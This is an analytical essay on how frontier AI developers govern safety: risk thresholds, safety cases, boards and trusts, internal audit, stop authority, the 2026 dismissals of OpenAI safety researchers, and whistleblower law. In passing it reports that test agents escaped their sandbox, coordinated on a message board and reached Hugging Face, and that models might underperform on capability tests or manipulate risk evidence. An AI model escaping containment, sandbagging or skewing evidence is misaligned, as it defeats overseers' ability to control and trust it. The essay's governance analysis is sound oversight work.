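More measurable thresholds would leave less to interpretation. Among the frameworks METR compared in December 2025, those of xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, relied most heavily on numerical benchmarks. Most companies were vaguer. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies they scored less than 25 percent for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because the companies used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores cover written policies, which may differ from what staff do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, makes a similar complaint about the High threshold for cybersecurity.

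A numerical threshold also needs a rule for uncertainty. Under METR's estimate, Anthropic's threshold of double would have counted as crossed if the company had agreed in advance to use the top of the confidence interval, but not if it had agreed to use the bottom. This choice can matter more than the headline figure, though few people would notice it in a policy document.

Numerical tests also go out of date, and a model might deliberately underperform on them. A developer under pressure could design its models or its tests so that the results stay just below the threshold.

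### Commitments fixed in advance

Anthropic's old pledge was a commitment fixed in advance, and it failed because the company could withdraw it. A smaller commitment has gone better. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to look for them, by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported success in October 2026.

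The goal had a deadline, which gave outsiders something definite to check, although Anthropic assessed the result itself. It was also a research project that the company wanted to finish and was moderately confident it could complete. A promise to stop a profitable launch is harder to keep, and developers who only make promises they expect to keep will avoid making it.

### Written reasons and advance notice

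Written reasons for each waiver would make it easier to tell a careful reviewer from a pressured one. OpenAI and Anthropic have each adopted part of this idea. OpenAI would have to acknowledge any adjustment it made to its rules under its clause about rivals, and Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

A developer's reasons for waiving a safety rule can become boilerplate, or the developer can withhold the evidence behind them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers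 how to go faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word. At least one person outside management should see the full reasons for a waiver and be able to reject them.

Notice before a framework changes would give people time to object. Anthropic publishes each new version, with a list of changes, on or before the day it takes effect, but it does not promise a minimum notice period. Readers can still see from the record that there have been nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and that in May 2025 the company stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. OpenAI gave some notice by telling the public that it was rewriting its framework, but people cannot object to wording they have not seen.

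A waiting period for every change would delay improvements too. Requiring notice only when a company weakens its rules would avoid this, but someone would have to decide what counts as weakening. Anthropic described its April 2026 changes, which included new wording for the research-automation threshold, as mostly clarifications. Outsiders might disagree about a change like that, and a company that wanted to avoid the wait would have an incentive to call its changes clarifications.

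### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to explain why its safety measures as a whole should work, rather than check a model against a list of controls. By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and said that its new requirements slowed releases but gave it more confidence. Anthropic has moved in the same direction since 2024, when it began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold.

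Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that a safety case can use: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that outside controls would prevent harm even if it has that ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

Arguments based on a model's capabilities, controls or intentions can each fail. OpenAI can hardly argue that Astra lacks dangerous hacking skills after placing it at the Critical level. An argument from controls depends on the controls working, and a case for the July tests that relied on the sandbox would have been wrong. Evidence about a model's intentions may be the least reliable, because AI systems increasingly help to produce it. Anthropic warns that once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, the AI might manipulate the evidence.

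A safety case also does not settle who decides whether its argument is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each developer's case is adequate. But under Anthropic's current policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide.

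## Can boards, committees and internal auditors stop a decision?

The executives who interpret and rewrite safety rules formally answer to a board of directors, which can normally overrule a chief executive or dismiss one who refuses to comply. But the board may struggle to enforce its decision, because the company also depends on staff and investors who may side with the executive, as they did when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

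### How OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman and lost control

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit whose board had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success. In the autumn of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, secretly sent memos to three fellow board members. They had been discussing for weeks whether Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, his second-in-command, were fit to run the company. This account comes from *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

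The memos ran to about seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary, according to a summary of the article, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*. Sutskever alleged in them that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors and deceived them about internal safety procedures. The reporters also obtained notes by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters describing the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors thought it proved that they could not trust Altman with such a powerful technology.

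On 17 November the board dismissed Altman in a virtual meeting and removed Brockman as a director. Brockman quit in protest. Sutskever and the three recipients of his memos held a majority of four of the six seats. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave almost no details.

When the board dismissed Altman, Thrive, a venture capital firm, was about to close a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would let many employees sell shares worth millions of dollars. "We just immediately went to war," its founder, Josh Kushner, told Farrow and Marantz. Thrive put the investment on hold. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Most of OpenAI's staff, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and Sutskever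 and two of the three directors who had voted with him had left the board.

The law firm WilmerHale then conducted dozens of interviews, examined 30,000 documents and found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to the dismissal, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", as Mandaro, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman and Adds Three Other Directors*. The new board treated this as an exoneration and gave him back his seat. But the finding that the old board did not have to remove him does not settle whether it had good enough reasons to do so.

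### Why the votes were not enough

The directors had more evidence about their chief executive than most boards see, but much of it came from one insider, and they could not easily show it to anyone. Sutskever had sent the memos as disappearing messages. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi reads this as a sign that Sutskever was afraid of Altman, which is plausible. Secrecy may have been the only way to get the information to the board, but it made it hard for the directors to persuade anyone else.

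Reid Hoffman, an investor and former board member, recalled looking for embezzlement or sexual harassment and finding nothing. In a tense call after the dismissal, directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. They would have needed that admission less if they had had a case they were ready to publish.

Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, since the share sale was in doubt without him. They may also have been loyal to him, or angry that nobody would explain why the board had thrown their company into chaos. The letter they signed does not show which of these motives moved them. Whatever their motives, the directors could not replace most of the workforce, and Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable.

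Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board. Their power came from being able to withhold money and offer jobs, which they could do without settling whether Altman had been honest.

A board may still be able to stop a dangerous release. Delaying a product for three months is a much smaller act than dismissing the chief executive, and few employees would resign over it. But if the chief executive refuses to accept the delay, the board's last resort is dismissal, which failed at OpenAI in 2023. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, an April 2026 Bloomberg opinion column, Olson saw little chance of another such dismissal and wrote that the new directors were putting OpenAI under more pressure to deliver returns for investors.

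### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Directors of this type of company must consider a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to the change on conditions, some of which OpenAI accepted in a memorandum with California.

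The Foundation and the company have separate boards, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades OpenAI on its promises. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. California's memorandum had given the Foundation a year to add one more director who did not serve on both boards, and Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline.

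The campaign concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". That is an opponent's judgement, and an overlapping board does have the advantage that it is harder to withhold information from directors who also run the company's affairs than from separate charity trustees. The drawback is that the same nine people must decide when the mission should override company interests they helped to set.

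Private investments may make this harder. The campaign cites evidence from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that two directors, Altman and Adam D'Angelo, and the company's president, Brockman, held shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. It calls such deals self-dealing. Owning shares in a supplier does not by itself show that anyone chose the supplier for the wrong reason, but it is a conflict of interest that a safety overseer is better off without.

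TechCrunch, reporting Christiano's appointment at OpenAI, wrote that the committee has the final say on whether the company releases new models, but OpenAI's April 2025 framework gives the decision to the company's leadership and allows the board to reverse it. The difference could matter when the committee has not finished its work, because a release that needs its approval has to wait, while a release it can only reverse goes ahead unless its members act in time.

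The committee is not publicly known to have blocked a release. When Christiano joined, Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views. The memorandum requires the Foundation to give the committee adequate staff and resources, but in November 2025 the coalition Not For Private Gain doubted that a handful of part-time directors could do the job.

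### What Christiano's appointment changes

Christiano knows the technology better than almost any outside director could. While working at OpenAI between 2017 and 2021, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government's AI standards centre. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable.

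Paul Christiano can attend OpenAI's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). This still helps with one of the old board's problems, since he can hear management's plans directly and is well able to question them. It does less about the leverage of staff and investors. He is one member of a committee whose strongest decisions would still need a willing board to enforce them.

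*OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as a public relations move during an uproar over safety. OpenAI might have wanted good publicity and still have chosen a director who will challenge the company. Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

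### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company, who choose and can remove a growing share of its directors. Existing trustees pick new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board as its seventh director, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority, which means there were at least four.

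This arrangement is stronger than OpenAI's in one respect, because the trustees have no shares that could lose value from a delay and do not sit on the company's board. But they are further from the decisions. Except in the special cases where the Trust must approve a risk report, trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them with people who would overrule the chief executive, and the release could happen before they managed either.

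The Trust's power also has a limit that recalls 2023. Its terms, as announced, allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent. There is a reasonable case for this, since trustees who choose their own successors might one day behave badly and nobody else could remove them. But it also means the trustees are most secure when they avoid anything a large majority of investors would strongly oppose. The trustees have never publicly fought management, so nobody knows how such a fight would end.

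### How twelve companies describe their oversight

OpenAI and Anthropic at least describe who oversees their executives. Google DeepMind has become less specific. An earlier version of its framework named three internal councils responsible for oversight, and version 3.0 replaced them with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Meta mentions a leadership team that takes part in decisions, but no board committee for AI risk. xAI promises regular reviews of whether it follows its own policy, but doesn't say that anyone independent will conduct them.

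Stelling and colleagues scored each company's framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment, and a firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher first scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores. The overall median was 18 percent, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent.

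The table gives some of the governance scores, in percent. Internal audit is a unit inside the company, independent of management, that tells the board whether controls work.

| Company | Board risk committee | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 | 75 | 25 | 49 |
| OpenAI | 90 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Microsoft | 10 or less | 25 | 50 | 25 |
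| Naver | 90 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| xAI | 10 or less | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Meta | 10 or less | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 10 or less | 0 | 10 | 12 |

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 percent for giving a board-level body explicit responsibility for AI risk. Both scored zero on internal audit, as did Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Cohere. On paper, OpenAI's committee can demand any report but has no independent unit to check whether the reports are accurate.

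These scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company can score well on a policy it ignores, or badly because it wrote little about its strict practices. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document it had promised. They also scored whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is. OpenAI scored 90 percent, yet its public account of the July 2026 break-in does not disclose whether the committee had heard of the earlier warnings. A similar exercise in October 2023 would have correctly recorded that OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive.

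The scores also call for caution for two smaller reasons. SaferAI, which produced them, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. The low marks for internal audit are still informative, because large companies ordinarily have an independent audit unit and have little reason to hide it.

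Stelling and colleagues found that a company would score 75 percent on governance if it adopted the best commitment made by any of the twelve companies on each criterion. The median score is 20 percent. Combining the best commitments on analysing and evaluating risk would score only 39 percent. Weak governance seems easier to fix because companies already know how to set up a risk committee, while nobody may yet know how to measure some AI risks well.

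### Duties without a named owner

Even a good set of committees can leave a task unassigned. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for such gaps with methods that safety engineers use on aircraft and chemical plants. They combined several developers' published policies and the relevant laws into a description of a typical company that uses AI agents to write its code. For each action meant to keep the agents under control, they asked who carries it out, what information that person receives, and how that person would know something was wrong.

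No one was named to keep the access rules up to date, to report incidents, or to assess catastrophic risk and file quarterly summaries, which California law requires. The authority to pause a model, restrict it or divert its work elsewhere also had no named owner.

They also found that the company had a named role for widening a model's use before an audit was complete, but none for narrowing it again. Someone who wants to restrict a model's use must therefore first find out whom to ask, perhaps during an emergency.

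Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have assigned these duties privately. Their typical company is also a composite, so a gap in it need not exist at any real developer, and they accept that other analysts might have found different gaps in the same documents. One of the four researchers works at SaferAI, so their analysis is not wholly independent of the twelve-company scoring. Still, the finding about pause authority fits OpenAI's disclosure in August 2026, when the company promised to clarify who may pause work or approve a restart but did not name anyone. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* points out that leaving a duty without an assigned owner is especially awkward when the duty is a legal one.

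### Separating risk-takers, checkers and auditors

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk among three groups. The managers who run the business take the risks and answer for them. A separate risk team sets limits and challenges the managers. Internal auditors, who are independent of both, tell the board whether the limits and challenges are working.

In the July 2026 case, the researchers running the hacking test would have been accountable for the risk that agents might escape. A risk team with no stake in the test results would have decided whether the isolation was good enough and, on 27 June, whether the run could continue. Auditors might later have picked a few old security alerts and traced who had heard about each one, which could have shown where news of the agents' message board was held up.

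At present, the roles of making decisions and challenging them are blurred. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which role Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is supposed to have, because the officer approves training and releases but also oversees compliance with the policy. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to a separate risk team. It scored 90 percent as an advisory committee but only 50 percent as a challenge to management, because the company's leaders can decide without it.

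A risk team that is separate from the engineers it checks may lack their expertise, since the people best able to judge whether a sandbox will hold are often the people who built it. Without that knowledge, the team will either approve work without properly checking it or obstruct it needlessly. To prevent this, a developer would have to move some of its best engineers into checking, and pay and promote them as well as it does the ones who build models.

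### What internal auditors could do

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how internal auditing might work. The head of internal audit would report directly to the board and propose what to examine over the coming months. The board would approve the plan, so managers could not steer auditors away from an awkward subject. The auditors would then gather evidence, which could include incident records, staff interviews and computer logs, and report what they found.

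They could look at the models, the systems around them or how the company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues compare the three as follows.

| Subject of the audit | Typical question | How quickly the answer goes out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Do tests for dangerous abilities reflect how the model really behaves? | Quickly | High |
| Surrounding systems | Do access controls, monitoring and incident response work? | Moderately | Medium |
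| Governance | Can people raise a problem, and who can override a decision? | Slowly | Low |

Developers already pay outside specialists to test models, so a governance audit would probably add the most for the least trouble. It needs few scarce experts and does not delay a launch. It also suits the failures of 2026, in which staff noticed something but the information did not reach the right people.

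Timing the audits is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could come after three of them. Continuous auditing would keep up, but it would take time from the safety staff whose work is being checked. Giving auditors full access is also risky, because a spy could steal whatever they can read. One answer is to employ a head of audit who sees the most sensitive material and to hire outside specialists for narrower jobs.

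The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a reason to set up internal audit. It asks signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company is managing the most serious risks properly, though it does not require this to be an internal audit unit.

Internal audit has a long record in other industries, but Gomez and colleagues propose a design without testing it at an AI developer. An auditor also cannot stop a release. She can tell the board that a safeguard does not work, but the board has to act. If most directors also want the release, her independence from management may achieve little.

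### A named owner and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record of each important decision before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who decided, and whether the action can still be stopped or undone. Someone would add the outcome later. The public would see a summary with the decision-maker's name, while the evidence and the challengers' names would stay confidential.

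They would apply this well before a release, because by the time a chief executive approves a launch, other people have already chosen which tests to run and which incidents to call minor. One example is the advice on 27 June that the test run did not need to stop. If one named person had been required to write down the reason for that advice, that person might have asked what the agents were using the message board for. At the least, OpenAI would now be able to give the reason.

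AI agents would need owners as well, because an agent can keep running after the employee who launched it has moved to other work. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date after which the agent stops unless someone renews it.

They ask a company to show that someone has used its stop authority or tested it in front of an independent observer, or else to admit that neither has happened. In a simple test, the observer could report a staged emergency during a real training run, without warning the staff on duty, and time how long they take to find the person who can order a halt and then to stop the run. NVIDIA already promises regular safety drills, for which Stelling and colleagues gave it a score of 75 percent.

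A drill would reveal a missing phone number or a broken shutdown tool, but much less about whether anybody would give the order with billions of dollars at stake. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had been worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 show that it can halt training. But management chose those pauses, so they don't show whether a board or committee could impose one on an unwilling chief executive.

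Counting how often a company stops a decision is a poor way to judge its oversight, because a high count can mean alert overseers or careless engineers. Rosenbacke and colleagues think it is more useful to count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. But a company could easily inflate that count with trivial changes, so someone would need to read the records behind it.

### Would named decision-makers play it safe?

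People who know they will be blamed for a bad outcome may choose whatever is easiest to defend. A manager might refuse a useful release, or require so many reviews that nobody could call her reckless. At a company racing its competitors, she might instead approve whatever they have approved, because she could then say she had followed normal practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that too much personal exposure distorts decisions. They reply that a review should judge how someone decided, not how things turned out.

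Suppose a careful approval has a 1 percent chance of leading to an accident and a careless one has a 5 percent chance. If the company punishes whoever approved a release that went wrong, a careful manager still has a 1 percent chance of punishment, which she can avoid only by refusing to approve the release. If it punishes bad procedure instead, she can approve the release without that risk and still has a reason to be careful.

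In the same example, a company that opens a review only after an accident will catch about 5 in every 100 careless approvals, and people will learn from the other 95 that carelessness usually goes unnoticed. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also open a review when there are credible signs of bad procedure, but somebody has to find those signs. Internal auditors could look for them by sampling decisions that turned out well.

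A manager can also follow a procedure without taking it seriously, by answering each warning politely and then doing what she already intended. The reviewer has to judge whether the answers were any good, which takes expertise and some willingness to annoy powerful people. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that judging the process reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, and that a complex failure can't always be traced to one person. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they also have a stake in the subject.

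Their proposal seems sound for decisions like the one on 27 June, where a few people had relevant evidence and a choice to make. It works less well if nobody has written a warning for the decision-maker to answer. Employees are the most likely to write one, but they will be slower to do so if they expect to lose their jobs for it.

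## What happens when employees object?

Engineers and safety researchers usually see a danger before executives do, because they run the tests and read the logs. Directors rely largely on managers' reports, so a warning from staff may be the only independent evidence they receive against a plan that managers support. If that warning never reaches them, they do not know about the danger and cannot ask executives why they went ahead.

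### Where a warning can stop

An employee may keep a worry to herself because she is unsure of it or fears for her job. If she speaks up, her manager may soften the message or decide it isn't worth passing on. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when on-call staff knew about the agents' message board but the leaders in charge of incident response did not.

Company leaders can also hear a warning and reject it. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's team on long-term risks. Leike resigned in May 2024 after a long disagreement with the company's leaders about its priorities. His team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research, as CNBC reported that July. OpenAI disbanded the team after both men announced that they were leaving.

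An executive can overrule a warning without oversight having failed. Safety staff worry about many things that never happen, and a developer that stopped work for each of them would finish very little. But the executive should be able to explain why she went ahead, and someone else should be able to check her explanation.

Punishing an employee for a warning does most of its damage by discouraging other employees from speaking up later. Suppose staff voice a worry 80 percent of the time, managers pass it on 80 percent of the time, and executives take it seriously 80 percent of the time. About half of all worries then have some effect. If a colleague's dismissal makes staff half as likely to voice a worry, that share falls to about a quarter, even though managers and executives behave as before. The board would also hear fewer complaints and might conclude that things were improving.

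### The emails about monitoring

Months before OpenAI's models escaped their tests in 2026, two employees emailed top executives, warning that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) relied on messages its reporters had seen. According to a summary The Straits Times printed with the article, OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

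The newspaper concluded that OpenAI had ignored the employees. If executives answered them by citing the timetable, "overruled" would be more accurate. Overruling them is arguably worse, because it means the executives knew about the warning when they decided to go ahead.

The two employees seem to have been right, since OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face break-in described the same gap in monitoring. Acting on their emails might still not have prevented the attack, because staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

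### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's inquiry into the break-in. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases and had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Over a thousand employees of AI companies had called for such a slowdown in an open letter in July.

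The dismissals followed a leak to The Information, a technology news site, which reported on 1 September that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", and the company went looking for the source.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who had helped METR investigate the break-in. Some of them had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings held at the same hour. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers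 Over Signal Chats* gives the date of the dismissals as 1 October.

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They also posted on X, and The Indian Express (2026) reprinted some of the posts. The table combines these accounts, so its middle column gives OpenAI's reasons only as the researchers remember them.

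| | Reason OpenAI gave in person | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong, or when |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and checked with his managers |
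| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI later added that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

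### What remains unverified

Nobody outside the dispute has established who spoke to The Information, whether any of the three passed on company secrets, or what the further breach of trust was. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's side. The three researchers had criticised the company openly while they worked there. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so, in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. A company also has good reason to protect model designs that could be worth billions of dollars. Disappearing messages make it harder to find out what somebody shared, though Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

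The researchers' strongest point is that they received no written explanation. The explanations OpenAI has given are hard to reconcile. Korbak says his manager cited his contact with METR, but Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune. Wang says she lost her job over access to an inbox, while a spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. These statements could all be true if the real complaint was about something else, but in that case the three researchers may not have been told what it was.

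Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (Associated Press, 2026). Proof that one of them broke a rule would not fully rule this out, since a company can punish its critics for breaking a rule that it lets others break. It would help to know how OpenAI has treated other employees who discussed work on Signal or kept access they no longer needed.

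OpenAI has fair reasons not to publish personnel files, but it could show them to the directors on its safety committee, who could also interview the three dismissed researchers. Its public statement mentions only an internal investigation. If the executives the researchers had been criticising can settle the matter without the committee, they do not have to explain the dismissals to anyone who can overrule them.

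### Why unclear rules deter staff either way

If the three researchers are right, their colleagues have learned that objecting can get them fired. Even if OpenAI is right that the researchers broke a rule, their colleagues still do not know what the three did. A careful employee who cannot tell which conversations with outside evaluators would be a breach will probably have fewer of them. She would bear all the consequences of a mistake, while a useful warning would mostly benefit other people.

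Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. His evidence is second-hand, and he has a stake in the dispute. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented. Their silence could be due to fear or to ordinary tact about colleagues who have lost their jobs.

The two sides also disagree about whether there was a clear rule to follow. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". OpenAI could do a lot to settle this by publishing the policies that applied in August, without discussing anyone's conduct.

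In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. By his account, OpenAI told him exactly which action he was fired for. Mowshowitz thinks being this specific made the company look worse and may explain why it said so little in 2026. That is speculation, but vagueness may well protect an employer's reputation. It is worse for the remaining staff, who have to avoid more when they know less about what a colleague did wrong.

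### Non-disparagement terms and the right to warn

OpenAI also used to restrict what people could say after they left. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement terms promising never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

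The following month, a group of current and former AI company employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to CNBC, they wrote that AI companies had "substantial non-public information" about the risks of their systems and only weak duties to share it with governments. They did not believe that specially designed company boards and trusts could overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight.

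The group asked companies not to use contracts to stop people criticising them over risk, and to create an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried them involved no illegal conduct.

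### What whistleblower law covers

California partly closed that gap with SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. The table compares it with the European rules and the main proposal in the US Congress.

| Measure | Status | Whom it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Other employees, contractors, and disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators |
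| EU whistleblower directive | In force, and extended to breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who learn of a breach through their work | Dangers that break no EU law. Its value to someone employed in the United States is doubtful |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US Congress) | A bill, introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors across the country | Disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. It protects nobody unless Congress enacts it |

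Under SB 53, an employee can report concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law sets a high bar by defining a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

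The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring wrote to superiors, which SB 53 allows. Even if their jobs qualified, they would have had to connect poor monitoring to a possible catastrophe, which became easier after the summer of 2026. Korbak, Balesni and Wang did the kind of work the law is meant to cover, and it might protect concerns they raised inside the company. It offers much less protection for conversations with METR or Greenblatt, because it does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell.

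An employee who sues under SB 53 need only show that her warning contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a high standard, that it would have taken the same action without the warning. This puts the burden of a but-for test on the employer, which could not meet it by citing an unspecified breach of trust.

The European directive is broader in that it can protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. The American bill would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if nobody had broken the law, and would stop employers from using contracts to remove that protection.

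None of these measures requires an executive to act on a warning. In August 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in and directly asked the company to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Protecting reports of "harmful" conduct would go further than most whistleblower laws do, but the request was not binding.

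### Anonymous channels to the board

SB 53 also requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its response. It must also share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any whom the report accuses, so a manager cannot keep a report from the board indefinitely.

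Quarterly reports to the board are too slow for a fast-moving incident. If someone had used such a channel on 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue, the report could have reached the board on schedule but months after the agents reached Hugging Face on 11 July. Urgent reports need to reach a director within hours, and somebody has to decide which ones are urgent.

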